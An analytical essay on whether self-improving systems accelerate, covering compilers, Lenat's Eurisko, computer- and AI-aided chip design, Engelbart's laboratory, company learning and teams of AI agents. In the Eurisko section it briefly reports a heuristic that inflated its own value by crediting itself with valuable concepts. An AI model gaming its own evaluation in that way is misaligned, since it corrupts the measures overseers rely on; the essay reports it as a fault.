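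People still do much of the work in that loop, and it has shown no sign of accelerating. Gains from optimization averaged 3 to 5 percent a year in Scott's test and a little over 1 percent in the LLVM test. If better programming tools had been enough to speed up optimization research, those gains should have come faster and faster. The tests used very different programs, so they don't prove that progress slowed, but they suggest that the remaining improvements were hard to find even with much better tools.

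### Eurisko

In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, set out to build a program that would improve its own methods of discovery. He had already written AM (Automated Mathematician), which started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One rule was to look for a more general version of any concept that had few examples. AM combined and altered its concepts until it reached counting numbers, multiplication and primes.

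After about 200 discoveries, AM began to run out of good ideas. The share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent, as Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. AM started defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that rules written for sets were a poor guide to arithmetic. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown likewise blame AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

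Eurisko was Lenat's attempt to fix this. It stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could use them to examine and rewrite any heuristic, including the ones for rewriting heuristics. Eurisko is a much better candidate for recursive self-improvement than a compiler, because a successful change would improve the search itself and not just its speed.

Generating useful new heuristics was harder than Lenat expected. AM had made its discoveries by altering short pieces of Lisp code, which worked because Lisp is closely related to mathematics. *EURISKO* (Lenat 1983) explains that when Lenat applied the same kinds of alteration to heuristics, the new rules were almost always useless or worse. All the later work depended on a new language that Lenat had to design himself, which split each heuristic into dozens of parts so that a small change would usually produce a rule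 that made sense.

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a reasonable starting fleet. Eurisko then altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Most human players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. A few were unusual, such as a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although Lenat had never played the game.

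The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules appeared only a week or so before the event, which would not have been enough time the year before. One rule Eurisko had learned, to choose nearly but not quite extreme designs, quickly led it to a ship that filled a key role in the new fleet. In this case, the program's earlier learning clearly sped up its later work.

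Lenat contributed heavily to Eurisko's success. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours he reviewed the results, removed bad heuristics and rewarded good ones. He credited himself with 60 percent of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40 percent, and said neither could have won alone. He also noticed a fault in which the program kept raising the value of a new heuristic that only found the most valuable concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

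Eurisko's results in mathematics were poor. After about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics. One was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function, such as factoring, before using it even once. But none was a powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already exhausted these fields. Eurisko did best in areas few people had explored, and many of its Traveller discoveries were loopholes in the rules.

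Improving the heuristics was also slow. Testing a new one took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because Eurisko might have to invent and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helped. Eurisko made some of its own Lisp code more efficient, but compilers make the same kind of gain. When it rewrote the code that controlled its search, it always introduced bugs.

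Haase remarks in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the "generation of automated super-mathematicians" AM had seemed to promise never appeared. Lenat himself moved on in 1984 to Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand.

### One bond

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why a compiler that optimizes itself doesn't keep improving by comparing it to a man who buys a single bond. The man earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once, from $100,000 to $100,500 a year. If he put $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvested four-fifths of the interest, his investment would grow by 4 percent a year for as long as he kept it up.

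He proposes to tell the two situations apart by giving the man some extra money and seeing whether his income keeps growing faster as a result. The compiler fails this test, because a copy of GCC that ran a thousand times faster would translate its own source code into exactly the same instructions, only sooner. The analogy is therefore right about self-compilation. But self-compilation gives the sceptic very little evidence against an explosion, because it never involved repeated feedback that could have exploded. It does support the objection to Good that a machine's ability to improve itself does not guarantee that it can keep doing so.

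The fixed point also depends on the source code staying the same. A compiler may not change what a program does, even when the program is the compiler itself. AI systems that write code for AI companies don't have this restriction, so the proof that a compiler must stop improving does not apply to them.

Eurisko doesn't fit the comparison to a single bond so well, because it reused some of its discoveries. In the comments below his essay, Yudkowsky says that it bought bonds with an interest rate too low for it to buy many more. That is a better description, and it makes Eurisko stronger evidence for the sceptic than any compiler, because even a program built to improve its own methods found few good improvements, and finding them took a lot of effort. But Eurisko was a single program on the computers of the early 1980s, and it relied on Lenat to check its results, so a computer a hundred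 times faster would have given him a hundred times as many to check each morning.

Reinvestment alone would not produce an explosion either. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point in the same comments, and Yudkowsky agreed that the outcome depends on the returns. The careful investor in Yudkowsky's own example has a returns exponent of exactly 1, so the growth rate never rises. Eurisko's progress would have accelerated only if each good heuristic had made the next one easier to find by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the search.

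## Computers that design computer chips

A modern processor contains billions of transistors, the tiny electronic switches that carry out its calculations. Nobody could arrange or check so many by hand, so engineers design chips on computers, and those chips go into the next generation of computers. Naam gives Intel as an example of this loop. He explains, in a passage that Vinding quotes, that more powerful computers run better simulations and let the design software take over more of the work from the hundreds of people designing each chip.

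A compiler gains from compiling itself only once, but for decades people have used computers to design the chips for better computers. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years. This became known as Moore's law. Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which is 14 doublings in 29 years.

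The company's slowing growth, which Naam cites, is a poor measure of the loop because sales depend on demand for chips. The chips themselves kept improving at about the same rate. Naam's conclusion still holds because that rate did not rise, but the loop did better than his example suggests.

### What the computers took over

Engineers drew the layout of Intel's first processor by hand and cut it out of sheets of red film. In the 1970s researchers at Berkeley wrote SPICE, a program that predicts the currents in a circuit before anyone builds it, and a Stanford program called SUPREM simulated the steps of manufacturing. With logic synthesis, which came into use in the late 1980s, engineers describe what a circuit should do in something like program code, and software works out which gates to use. A gate is a group of about four transistors that performs one logical operation.

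*Design* (2011), from the chip industry's joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), estimated how much the later steps helped.

| Year | New tool or method | Gain | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | – | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Automatic layout by the design team | 39% | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who can do every task for a block | 64% | 9,090 |
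| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 340% | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 39% | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated design software | 64% | 91,000 |
| 2003 | Integrated checking software | 38% | 125,000 |
| 2005 | More abstract descriptions of the design | 60% | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 200% | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores | 100% | 1,200,000 |

Designers' productivity rose 300-fold in 19 years, but most of the gain came from copying. The three kinds of reuse and the identical cores together multiplied productivity by about 37. More versatile engineers multiplied it by 1.6, and better software and more abstract descriptions together multiplied it by only 5. Reuse also depends on computers, because designers need them to connect the blocks and simulate the whole chip. But copying a finished block saves a designer the work of designing it again, however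 fast the computer is.

These are rough estimates by a consulting firm. A Japanese group put productivity in 1999 six times higher. The gains listed for 2003 and 2005 also match the forecasts in ITRS's *Design* (2001) to the decimal, so perhaps nobody ever measured them.

The ITRS calculated that a chip for a portable device cost $26 million to design in 2011, not counting software, and would have cost $7.7 billion without the advances since 1993. This is the same 300-fold gain expressed in dollars. Companies would have made simpler chips rather than spend $7.7 billion designing one.

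Designers used their extra productivity mainly to make more complicated chips, not to finish them much sooner. The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors forecast that a designer would handle about 100 times as many transistors by 2016, but that the time to design a new chip would fall only from 12 months to 9. In 2001, microprocessor teams already had twice as many people checking the design as creating it. Checking gets harder as chips grow because each extra input doubles the number of possible combinations of input values. A circuit with 128 inputs has 2^128 combinations. A computer twice as fast can test every combination for a circuit with only one more input in the same time. Engineers therefore have to test a sample or prove mathematically that parts of the design are correct.

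Design costs have kept rising. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that the consultancy IBS put the cost of designing a large chip for the 2-nanometre generation of manufacturing at $725 million, including $314 million for software and $154 million for checking the design. Such estimates tend to be too high. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* notes that the figure for an earlier generation fell from about $310 million to $106 million, either because the first estimate was wrong or because design got cheaper as engineers gained experience.

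### Better computers or bigger budgets

In the 1990s the chip industry worried that its designers would not keep up with its factories. The National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997) described a "design productivity crisis" in which chip complexity was growing by about 60 percent a year and designers' productivity by only 20 percent. At those rates, design teams would have had to grow almost 18-fold every ten years. Foster's *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013) uses a lower figure of 40 percent for manufacturing and remarks that the industry never felt the effects of the gap. One reason may be that design reuse helped productivity grow by an average of 31 percent a year between 1990 and 2011, according to ITRS figures.

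Spending and staff grew too, and a small extension of the earlier equation shows how that can produce a steady exponential. Suppose the rate of improvement is k × effort × level^r, where effort means the researchers and money that go into chips. If effort grows steadily and r is below 1, the technology settles into exponential growth:

growth rate = growth rate of effort ÷ (1 − r)

Economists estimate that the research effort behind Moore's law grew by about 7 percent a year from the early 1970s, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year. That implies an r of 0.8. If r had been 0, the same growth in effort would have improved chips by only 7 percent a year in the long run. If r had been 0.8 but effort had stopped growing, the rate of improvement would have fallen from 35 percent to about 9 percent a year by the time chips had improved another thousandfold.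 Chips improved quickly because existing technology helped so much with the next improvement, and the pace held steady because the industry kept spending more on research.

Planning probably also helped keep the pace steady. The ITRS set out what every part of the industry would need over the next 15 years, and when, so suppliers could aim for those dates. A company that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years has a strong reason to spend enough to match them, but little reason to spend much more.

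But r covers everything that makes the next improvement easier or harder, including faster computers, accumulated knowledge and the growing difficulty of the problems. An r of 0.8 could mean that computers help enormously with problems that get much harder each time, or that they hardly help with problems that get only a little harder. Telling these apart would require changing the computers while keeping everything else the same.

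### The drop-in test

Yudkowsky proposed this thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion* to answer Tim Tyler, a programmer and frequent critic of his. He portrayed Tyler as arguing that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler replied that he had not said quite that, but was happy to defend the idea that each generation of technology speeds up the next.

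In 2008, Yudkowsky asked how much Moore's law would slow down if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they could use the machines but not learn how they worked. He guessed that "not all that much happens", and that a doubling would take 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18. He added that he had never worked at Intel and was ready to be corrected.

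Computers that double in power every 18 months improve about 100-fold in ten years. If that improvement shortens the doubling time by only one month, the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to computing power is about 0.01.

One commenter objected that engineers could not have simulated Intel's latest research chips on 1998 computers, and that they also needed simulations to develop each new manufacturing process. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old computers at a cost that would still be small compared with its income. He granted that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder.

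Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel and run an AI laboratory in its process engineering area, thought the relationship between computing power and progress was probably close to linear. The slowest signal paths on a chip limit its speed, and engineers need realistic physical simulations to find them. With better simulations they can leave smaller safety margins. Harris said that linking many old computers would not have solved the problem, because programs that run well on many processors at once are hard to write and even harder to change.

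Yudkowsky asked Harris to estimate how better or worse computers would affect chip design. Harris guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could design a chip hundreds of times faster and try much more radical designs. With computers from ten years in the past, it would have to be extremely cautious, and new designs would appear much more slowly. But the manufacturing process limits the number of transistors on a chip, and much of the work on new processes consists of physical experiments. Harris therefore assumed, "very conservatively" in his words, that better computers would not speed up process development at all.

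Taken literally, that assumption means the number of transistors would double no faster than before, an even smaller effect than Yudkowsky had guessed. Harris's estimate refutes Yudkowsky on chip design but not on Moore's law in the strict sense. An effect of zero is surely too low, though, since the ITRS noted in 2011 that chip makers need simulations to correct the masks, the stencils through which light prints a circuit onto silicon, because the printed shapes differ from the drawn ones.

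The two halves of the test can also give very different results. Suppose a new chip takes 18 months of human work and physical experiments, plus 6 months of computing. Computers 100 times faster would shorten the project from 24 months to just over 18. With computers 100 times slower, the computing alone would take 50 years. Intel would avoid this by buying more machines and designing simpler chips, but losing good tools can still delay a project far more than better tools can speed it up.

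This weakens Tyler's best argument, made in his essay *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, that nobody could design a modern processor without a computer. That is true, but it only shows that chip designers need the computers they already have. An explosion depends on how much *better* computers would speed up the work, and a tool can be indispensable even if improving it would add little.

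Tyler raised the stronger objection that the test covers only Intel. He accepted that Intel's chips had only a minor direct effect on the company's own productivity. But they also helped the people who write its design software, build its equipment and publish the research it uses. A fair test would measure the effect of giving all of them better computers. That effect would certainly be larger, though nobody in the discussion tried to estimate it.

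By 2018, Intel's engineers had much faster computers than in earlier decades, but Moore's law had slowed. Intel's chief executive said in 2015 that doubling the number of transistors was taking closer to two and a half years than two. The company's next generation of chips came out years late, mainly because it had trouble manufacturing them. This isn't a clean test, since the problems had also become harder. But if slow computers had been the main limit on the number of transistors, progress should have sped up as computers improved.

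The debate also covered what would make the loop strong. Yudkowsky contrasted Intel's real engineers with imaginary ones who run as software on their own chips, and so think faster with every generation. Tyler expected machines to replace people in chip design gradually, with people checking the results less and less often, so he saw no reason for a sudden jump. But gradual replacement could still lead to sudden acceleration. As long as people do one slow step that everything else waits for, automating the other steps can bring only a limited gain, and much of the speed-up may come when that last step is automated.

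### AI designs chips

The use of AI in chip design began with layout. Google researchers trained a system, later named AlphaChip, to place the blocks of a chip by trial and error, and Google has used it for several generations of the TPU, its processor for AI. In the TPU v5e, it placed 10 blocks, with wires about 3 percent shorter than in layouts by Google's engineers. In Trillium, a TPU released in 2024, it placed 25 blocks, with wires about 6 percent shorter. A group at the University of California, San Diego, could not reproduce the advantage over existing methods, and Google replied that the group had skipped an essential part of the training. Even by Google's figures, the system improved one step of chip design by a few percent.

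AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Its contribution was even smaller. It found unnecessary bits in a circuit that TPUs use to multiply matrices. Google's engineers confirmed that removing the bits was safe, but their ordinary design software had independently found the same improvement.

The claims became much bigger in 2026. In August the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, a processor for running AI models in robots and drones. The company said that two people wrote the specification and its AI system designed and checked the whole chip in under two weeks. It also said the system can usually produce a new, fully checked version within 48 hours of a change to the specification.

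Redwood runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture, and has not yet been made as a chip of its own. FPGAs make it easy to try out new designs but are much slower than dedicated chips. Architect Labs projects that a manufactured version of Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. The Jetson also handles many other kinds of work, so specialization probably explains part of the gain.

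The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, reports that an AI model running on Redwood found improvements to Redwood's own timing and software. The article does not say how large the improvements were.

In November another design by AI agents, a general-purpose processor called Frostbite, did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional processor core in simulated tests (Downing, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, 2026). People chose the 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them (TechSpot, *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient*, 2026). On the other 15, Frostbite did 3.83 times as much work per watt as the conventional core, which implies about six times as much on the ten. The lower figure is still a large gain, and it better indicates how the processor would perform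 on new programs.

Ricursive Intelligence, founded by two of the researchers behind AlphaChip, aims to have AI design the chips that train better AI. Its announcement *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a language model that the company trained for $32 million, and a variant of it now runs the company's chip-design software. But the company built the model to run on Nvidia's chips and has not yet published any measured gains in chip design.

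A three- or fourfold gain from one design does not show that the next design will gain as much. A specialized chip saves energy by leaving out whatever its task doesn't need, and a designer can leave it out only once. Showing that the loop is accelerating would require several generations of chips, each designed by AI running on the previous one, with the gains arriving faster each time, and no company has published such a series.

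Redwood shows how the drop-in test changes when people do less of the work. Architect Labs' 48-hour figure excludes runs on the complete chip, because these have to wait for conventional design software to finish. Faster computers would shorten that wait. The elasticity that Yudkowsky put near zero in 2008 was low because people and experiments took up most of the time, and it should rise as AI does more of the design.

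### What still takes months or years

Chip companies as a whole have not become faster or more reliable. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips said their first manufactured version worked well enough to go into production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. The figure used to be around 30 percent, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, although a change in how the survey recruited people makes the older figures less comparable. Siemens EDA also found that checking designs takes about half of project time and that most projects are late. The survey can't show why, but its findings fit a long-standing pattern of engineers using better tools to attempt harder chips.

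Each failed version of a chip requires another round of manufacturing. Making an advanced chip takes about three months because the silicon goes through hundreds of steps in sequence. Suppose a company spends 24 months on a design and then needs two four-month rounds of manufacturing and testing. If AI cut the design time to two weeks, design would be almost 50 times faster, but the whole project would shrink only from 32 months to eight and a half, making it less than four times faster. Even instant design would then save only two more weeks. AI could still help by getting the chip right the first time, and FPGAs let designers try ideas without waiting for a factory.

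Better designs can use existing plants, but smaller transistors need a new manufacturing process and usually a new plant. IBS estimates that a large plant for 2-nanometre chips costs about $28 billion, compared with $20 billion for the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. The plant used a process that TSMC had already been running in Taiwan for years, so this period does not include the time it took to develop the process.

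## Organizations that set out to improve themselves

An organization can try to improve how it works, including how it makes improvements. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), made the clearest deliberate attempt. The computer mouse, his best-known invention, was one part of his plan for a small team to build tools that would help it build better tools.

### Engelbart's plan

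Engelbart (1962) observed in *Augmenting Human Intellect* that people rarely tackle a hard problem with their natural abilities alone. They also rely on artifacts, language, methods and training. Nielsen (2015) gives the example of multiplying 427 by 784, which is hard to do in your head but easy on paper. The pencil is an artifact, the numerals are a language, long multiplication is a method, and schoolwork provides the training. Engelbart wanted to treat the person and these aids as one system, and to redesign everything in it except the person's natural abilities. He thought intelligence was unlikely to be the limit on how well people solved problems, and he hoped for gains as large as those in travel since horses and sailing ships.

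Engelbart proposed to begin with computer programmers. Their work is difficult, but it is easy to test whether a program works, and a computer can process programs more easily than most other kinds of writing. The researchers would also have to write many programs themselves, so any tool that helped programmers would speed up the research. He called this the plan's "basic regenerative feature". A group of four to six people would develop tools that made them better at developing tools. They would quickly build rough versions of the most useful tools and use those to build the rest. Once the idea was shown to work, one group would keep improving the researchers' tools while another turned the results into systems for the outside world.

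Three decades later, *Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century* (Engelbart and Engelbart, 1991) applied the idea to whole companies. It divides a company's work into activities A, B and C. In a car company, A would be making cars, B would be improving the factory, and C would be improving how the people in B choose, test and introduce changes. C can also improve itself, so the company doesn't need a D to improve C, an E to improve D, and so on. All three activities involve finding out what is needed, making plans and learning from the results, so if C improves these general skills, it also gets better at its own work.

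### What the laboratory built

Engelbart's laboratory began receiving money in 1963, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, and the Computer History Museum puts its peak staff at 50. Engelbart (1969) described its progress in *Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques*, a report to NASA, one of its sponsors. At first the whole team shared a single display, and people could wait days between sessions. A new computer was about to serve 12 displays at once. The programmers had written a system for finding errors in programs, then used it to find errors in itself. They had designed programming languages that let them change their tools quickly. They wrote and edited the report with those tools.

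In December 1968 Engelbart showed the system to about a thousand computer specialists in San Francisco. He demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing in 90 minutes. According to SRI's *The inspiration behind the technology at your fingertips today*, the text he typed on stage also appeared on a screen at SRI's headquarters, miles away.

The tools were years ahead of their time, but it is much less clear whether they made the team faster at building tools. The evidence in the NASA report is mostly testimony. After an eight-hour session, Engelbart noted that he was writing "faster and more freely", and felt that such practice would speed up the growth of his intellectual abilities. The team agreed that constantly updating their documents helped their projects. But Engelbart wrote that people would have to use the tools for hundreds of hours before anyone could judge how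 much difference they made.

The laboratory fell apart in the early 1970s. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) describes how several of its most experienced engineers left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, which later played a leading role in developing the personal computer. Engelbart had volunteered to run the information centre for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, hoping that the network's users would adopt his system. Many only wanted a library and preferred simpler email programs to his. In 1972 he put his staff into weekly discussion groups about themselves and the laboratory, which exposed deep conflicts without settling them. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, stopped its funding in 1974, and SRI sold the project in 1977.

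Some of the trouble came from the laboratory's practice of building tools for its own use. Bardini and Friedewald quote a 1973 memo by Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, who wrote that his colleagues tended to see the network's needs in terms of their own system and so sometimes misunderstood those needs. People who build tools for themselves get quick feedback, but they may be learning what suits only a small group of experts.

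### UberTool

In 2008 Hanson used Engelbart's laboratory as a test case in a debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined a company, UberTool, with a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. UberTool spends millions on improving them, keeps the main results secret, and enters the market only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped improve one another, but by his count this has substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy at most three times in history.

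Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer to the UberTool plan than anyone else he knew of, although Engelbart never planned to take over the world. Engelbart understood the potential of computers long before most people, had a skilled team, and worked on tools that were unusually useful for improving one another. Yet his team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a few more big ideas would have made much difference, even if Engelbart could have seen a modern computer. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, usually from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why anyone who rejected the UberTool story should believe the same story about a small team of AI minds.

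Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would fail, but put more weight on the work the tools didn't make easier. A word processor makes it much easier to move a paragraph, but most of the work in writing is thinking of something to say. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work was struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent would be 2 percent. The tools likewise helped people inventing better computers record their ideas, but did little to help them have ideas. Yudkowsky therefore thought Engelbart's laboratory was more like a compiler that speeds itself up once than like a chain reaction.

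A small company also gets most of its technology from outside. If UberTool produces 1 percent of the progress it depends on, making its own staff 50 percent more productive speeds up that progress by only half a percent. Yudkowsky thought the result would be different if UberTool's product were a mind that could take over more and more of the work done by engineers elsewhere.

Yudkowsky had suggested that modern computers made office workers only about 10 percent more productive. Hanson found this hard to believe, even for the task of creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only the part of the gain that feeds into still better tools. Neither man had measurements, so we can only guess how strong Engelbart's loop was. His laboratory is also a single case, and it lost its staff and money partly because of quarrels unrelated to the returns to better tools. Still, if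 the loop had been very strong, its effects should have shown within ten years.

The two explanations imply different things for AI. If the main obstacle was that people had to do the thinking, AI systems that can think of good ideas would remove it. If tools improve mainly through contact with huge numbers of users, an AI improving itself in isolation would have the same problem Engelbart had. A company that already sells its AI to the public would avoid this problem, because its customers would supply the small insights.

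### Companies that learn and forget

Large companies are a better test of whether organizations can keep improving themselves, because they have thousands of employees, often millions of customers, and much more money than Engelbart had. Naam considers companies such as Intel to be superhuman intelligences already.

Companies learn from experience. In 1936 the American engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. American shipyards mass-produced Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship, during the Second World War, and the labour per ship fell by 12 to 24 percent with each doubling. Later research showed that new equipment accounted for a good part of that decline.

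Learning of this kind is a feedback loop, because a more productive shipyard finishes more ships and so gains experience faster. But the loop is weak. With Wright's 20 percent and a fixed number of workers, productivity grows roughly as the square root of time. If it doubled between the end of the first year and early in the fifth, it would not double again until the nineteenth. The returns exponent is about −1, so productivity rises by a smaller absolute amount each year.

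Companies also forget what they learn. Linda Argote and colleagues estimated in 1990, from the Liberty ship records, that shipyards lost about a quarter of their accumulated experience every month, which would leave only 3 percent after a year. Other estimates of the loss are much lower. The economist Lanier Benkard found that Lockheed kept about 61 percent of its experience from one year to the next while building its L-1011 airliner. Even at that rate, a company with steady production would never retain more than about two years' worth of experience, so its productivity would level off.

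The best evidence on deliberate improvement comes from an experiment in India. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues randomly chose textile firms near Mumbai to receive five months of free management consulting, while a control group received only a one-month assessment. The consultants introduced basic practices such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the full consulting were opening more factories. Eight or nine years after the experiment began, these firms had dropped about half of the new practices but were still better managed than the control group. Better management made the firms more productive and helped them expand, but it did not start a series of ever larger improvements.

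### Growing older and growing slower

Naam's evidence was that Intel and Google had grown more slowly as they got larger. Google's revenue more than tripled in 2003, from about $440 million to $1.5 billion, but rose by only 24 percent in 2010, from $23.7 billion to $29.3 billion. The company added over five times as much revenue in 2010 as in 2003, from a base 54 times as large. On these two points alone, the returns exponent would be about 0.4. Google's staff also grew more than tenfold in that time, so the exponent would presumably be lower with a fixed number of people.

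Naam was right that successful companies usually slow down, but age may explain this better than size. John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda studied census records that cover nearly all private employers in the United States, and found no relationship between size and growth when they compared firms of the same age. Without that comparison, small firms seemed to grow faster, because young firms grow fast if they survive and most young firms are small.

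Revenue is also a poor measure of self-improvement, as it was for Intel. About 30 years after its founding, Nvidia more than doubled its revenue two years in a row because demand for AI chips soared, not because its engineers had become twice as good at improving the company.

Survival is another possible measure. If companies kept getting better at improving themselves, old ones should be harder to drive out of business than young ones. In 2015 Madeleine Daepp, Geoffrey West and colleagues examined more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They found that a company's chance of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on how long it had been listed. About half were gone after a decade, whatever their industry. At that rate, about one in thirty would last 50 years.

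Many of the companies that disappeared had merged or been bought, sometimes at a high price, so disappearing doesn't always mean failing. Competition also hides absolute progress, because a company that doubles its productivity still loses ground if its rivals triple theirs. The study is therefore good evidence that companies don't build the kind of growing lead over competitors that UberTool was meant to build, but much weaker evidence about how fast they all improve together.

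### Why cities do better

Cities also bring many minds together, and they seem to benefit more from size. Luís Bettencourt, West and colleagues compared cities of different sizes in 2007 using the equation

output = constant × population^β

When β is 1, a city with twice as many people produces twice as much. The estimated β for American cities is 1.12 for total wages and 1.27 for new patents. A city twice as large therefore has about 9 percent higher wages and 21 percent more new patents per person. Crime also rises faster than population, while the need for roads and cables rises more slowly.

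If a city uses its output to support further population growth, a β above 1 works like a returns exponent above 1, and the equation gives an infinite population in finite time. Bettencourt and colleagues argued that a city would run short of resources before then unless a major innovation reset its growth. Each innovation would then have to arrive sooner than the last.

Real cities don't behave like this: in many countries, large cities grow no faster in percentage terms than small ones. The exponents come from comparing different cities, so they don't show what happens when one city doubles in size. Large cities also attract educated people and well-paid industries, so some of the difference would exist even if living close together made nobody more productive. The statistician Cosma Shalizi reanalyzed the American data in 2011 and found that population explained little of the variation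 in output per person, and that other curves fitted about as well as the power law.

West reported in his 2017 book *Scale* that companies' sales rise a little more slowly than their number of employees, with an exponent of about 0.9, so sales per employee are about 7 percent lower for each doubling of staff. He thinks growing companies add rules and administration that crowd out new ideas, whereas cities leave room for all kinds of people to try things. This fits Hanson's view that tools improve through many small insights from a large community. But companies also differ in what they make, and a supermarket chain needs far more staff than an oil company for the same sales, so the comparison can't show that growth made any particular company less inventive.

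### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to treating organizations as superhuman minds. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that human brains combine very inefficiently, and gave a chess game as an example. In 1999 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They had a day to vote on each move, with four talented young players to advise them and a forum for sharing analysis. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Near the end, the team's most influential adviser, Irina Krush, couldn't get her recommendation to the voters in time because an email was delayed, and they chose a weaker move.

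The crowd played far better than almost any of its members could have played alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. But he still beat tens of thousands of people. In 2025 a crowd of more than 143,000 did better, forcing a draw with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, in a form of chess with a shuffled starting position. That was still a modest result for so many people against one. We can't tell from either game how much the size of the crowd mattered, since a few strong players probably did most of the useful analysis.

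People combine badly partly because they exchange ideas mainly through language, and a study of 17 languages found that speech carries only about 39 bits of information per second. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 100 has 4,950. A company also can't copy its best engineer, and when she leaves, it loses much of what she knows.

Chess suits a single mind because a good move depends on understanding the whole position. Designing a processor requires more knowledge than any one person has, so a company does it far better than an individual. Companies are therefore superhuman in how much they can do, but not in how deeply they can think about a single problem. This makes them weak evidence about one AI that becomes much more intelligent than any person, but better evidence about AI that consists of many separate agents working together.

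### Teams of AI agents

AI agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task, and developers now often run many of them as a team. These teams avoid some of the problems that limit companies. A developer can copy a good agent as many times as the available computers allow, and can switch the whole team to a better model at once, while a shipyard has to train its workers one by one. Agents also read and write much faster than people. But tests in 2025 and early 2026 showed that coordination was still difficult.

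In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among several helpers. The system scored 90 percent higher than a single agent on the company's own test, but its agents read and wrote almost four times as much text in total. Most of the advantage may therefore have come from doing more work rather than from teamwork.

Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google, MIT and elsewhere separated these effects in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, team and task, with the same tools and computing budget. On a financial analysis task that divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than one agent. On a planning task where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. Teams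 also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task, so better models may reduce the benefit of adding agents.

Larger projects ran into the same difficulty. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming software, reported on experiments with hundreds of agents. It first let agents of equal rank choose their own tasks from a shared file, which each agent had to lock while updating. Twenty agents got only about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. The agents also avoided hard tasks. Cursor did much better when it had some agents make plans and others carry them out. Organized this way, the agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, though lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

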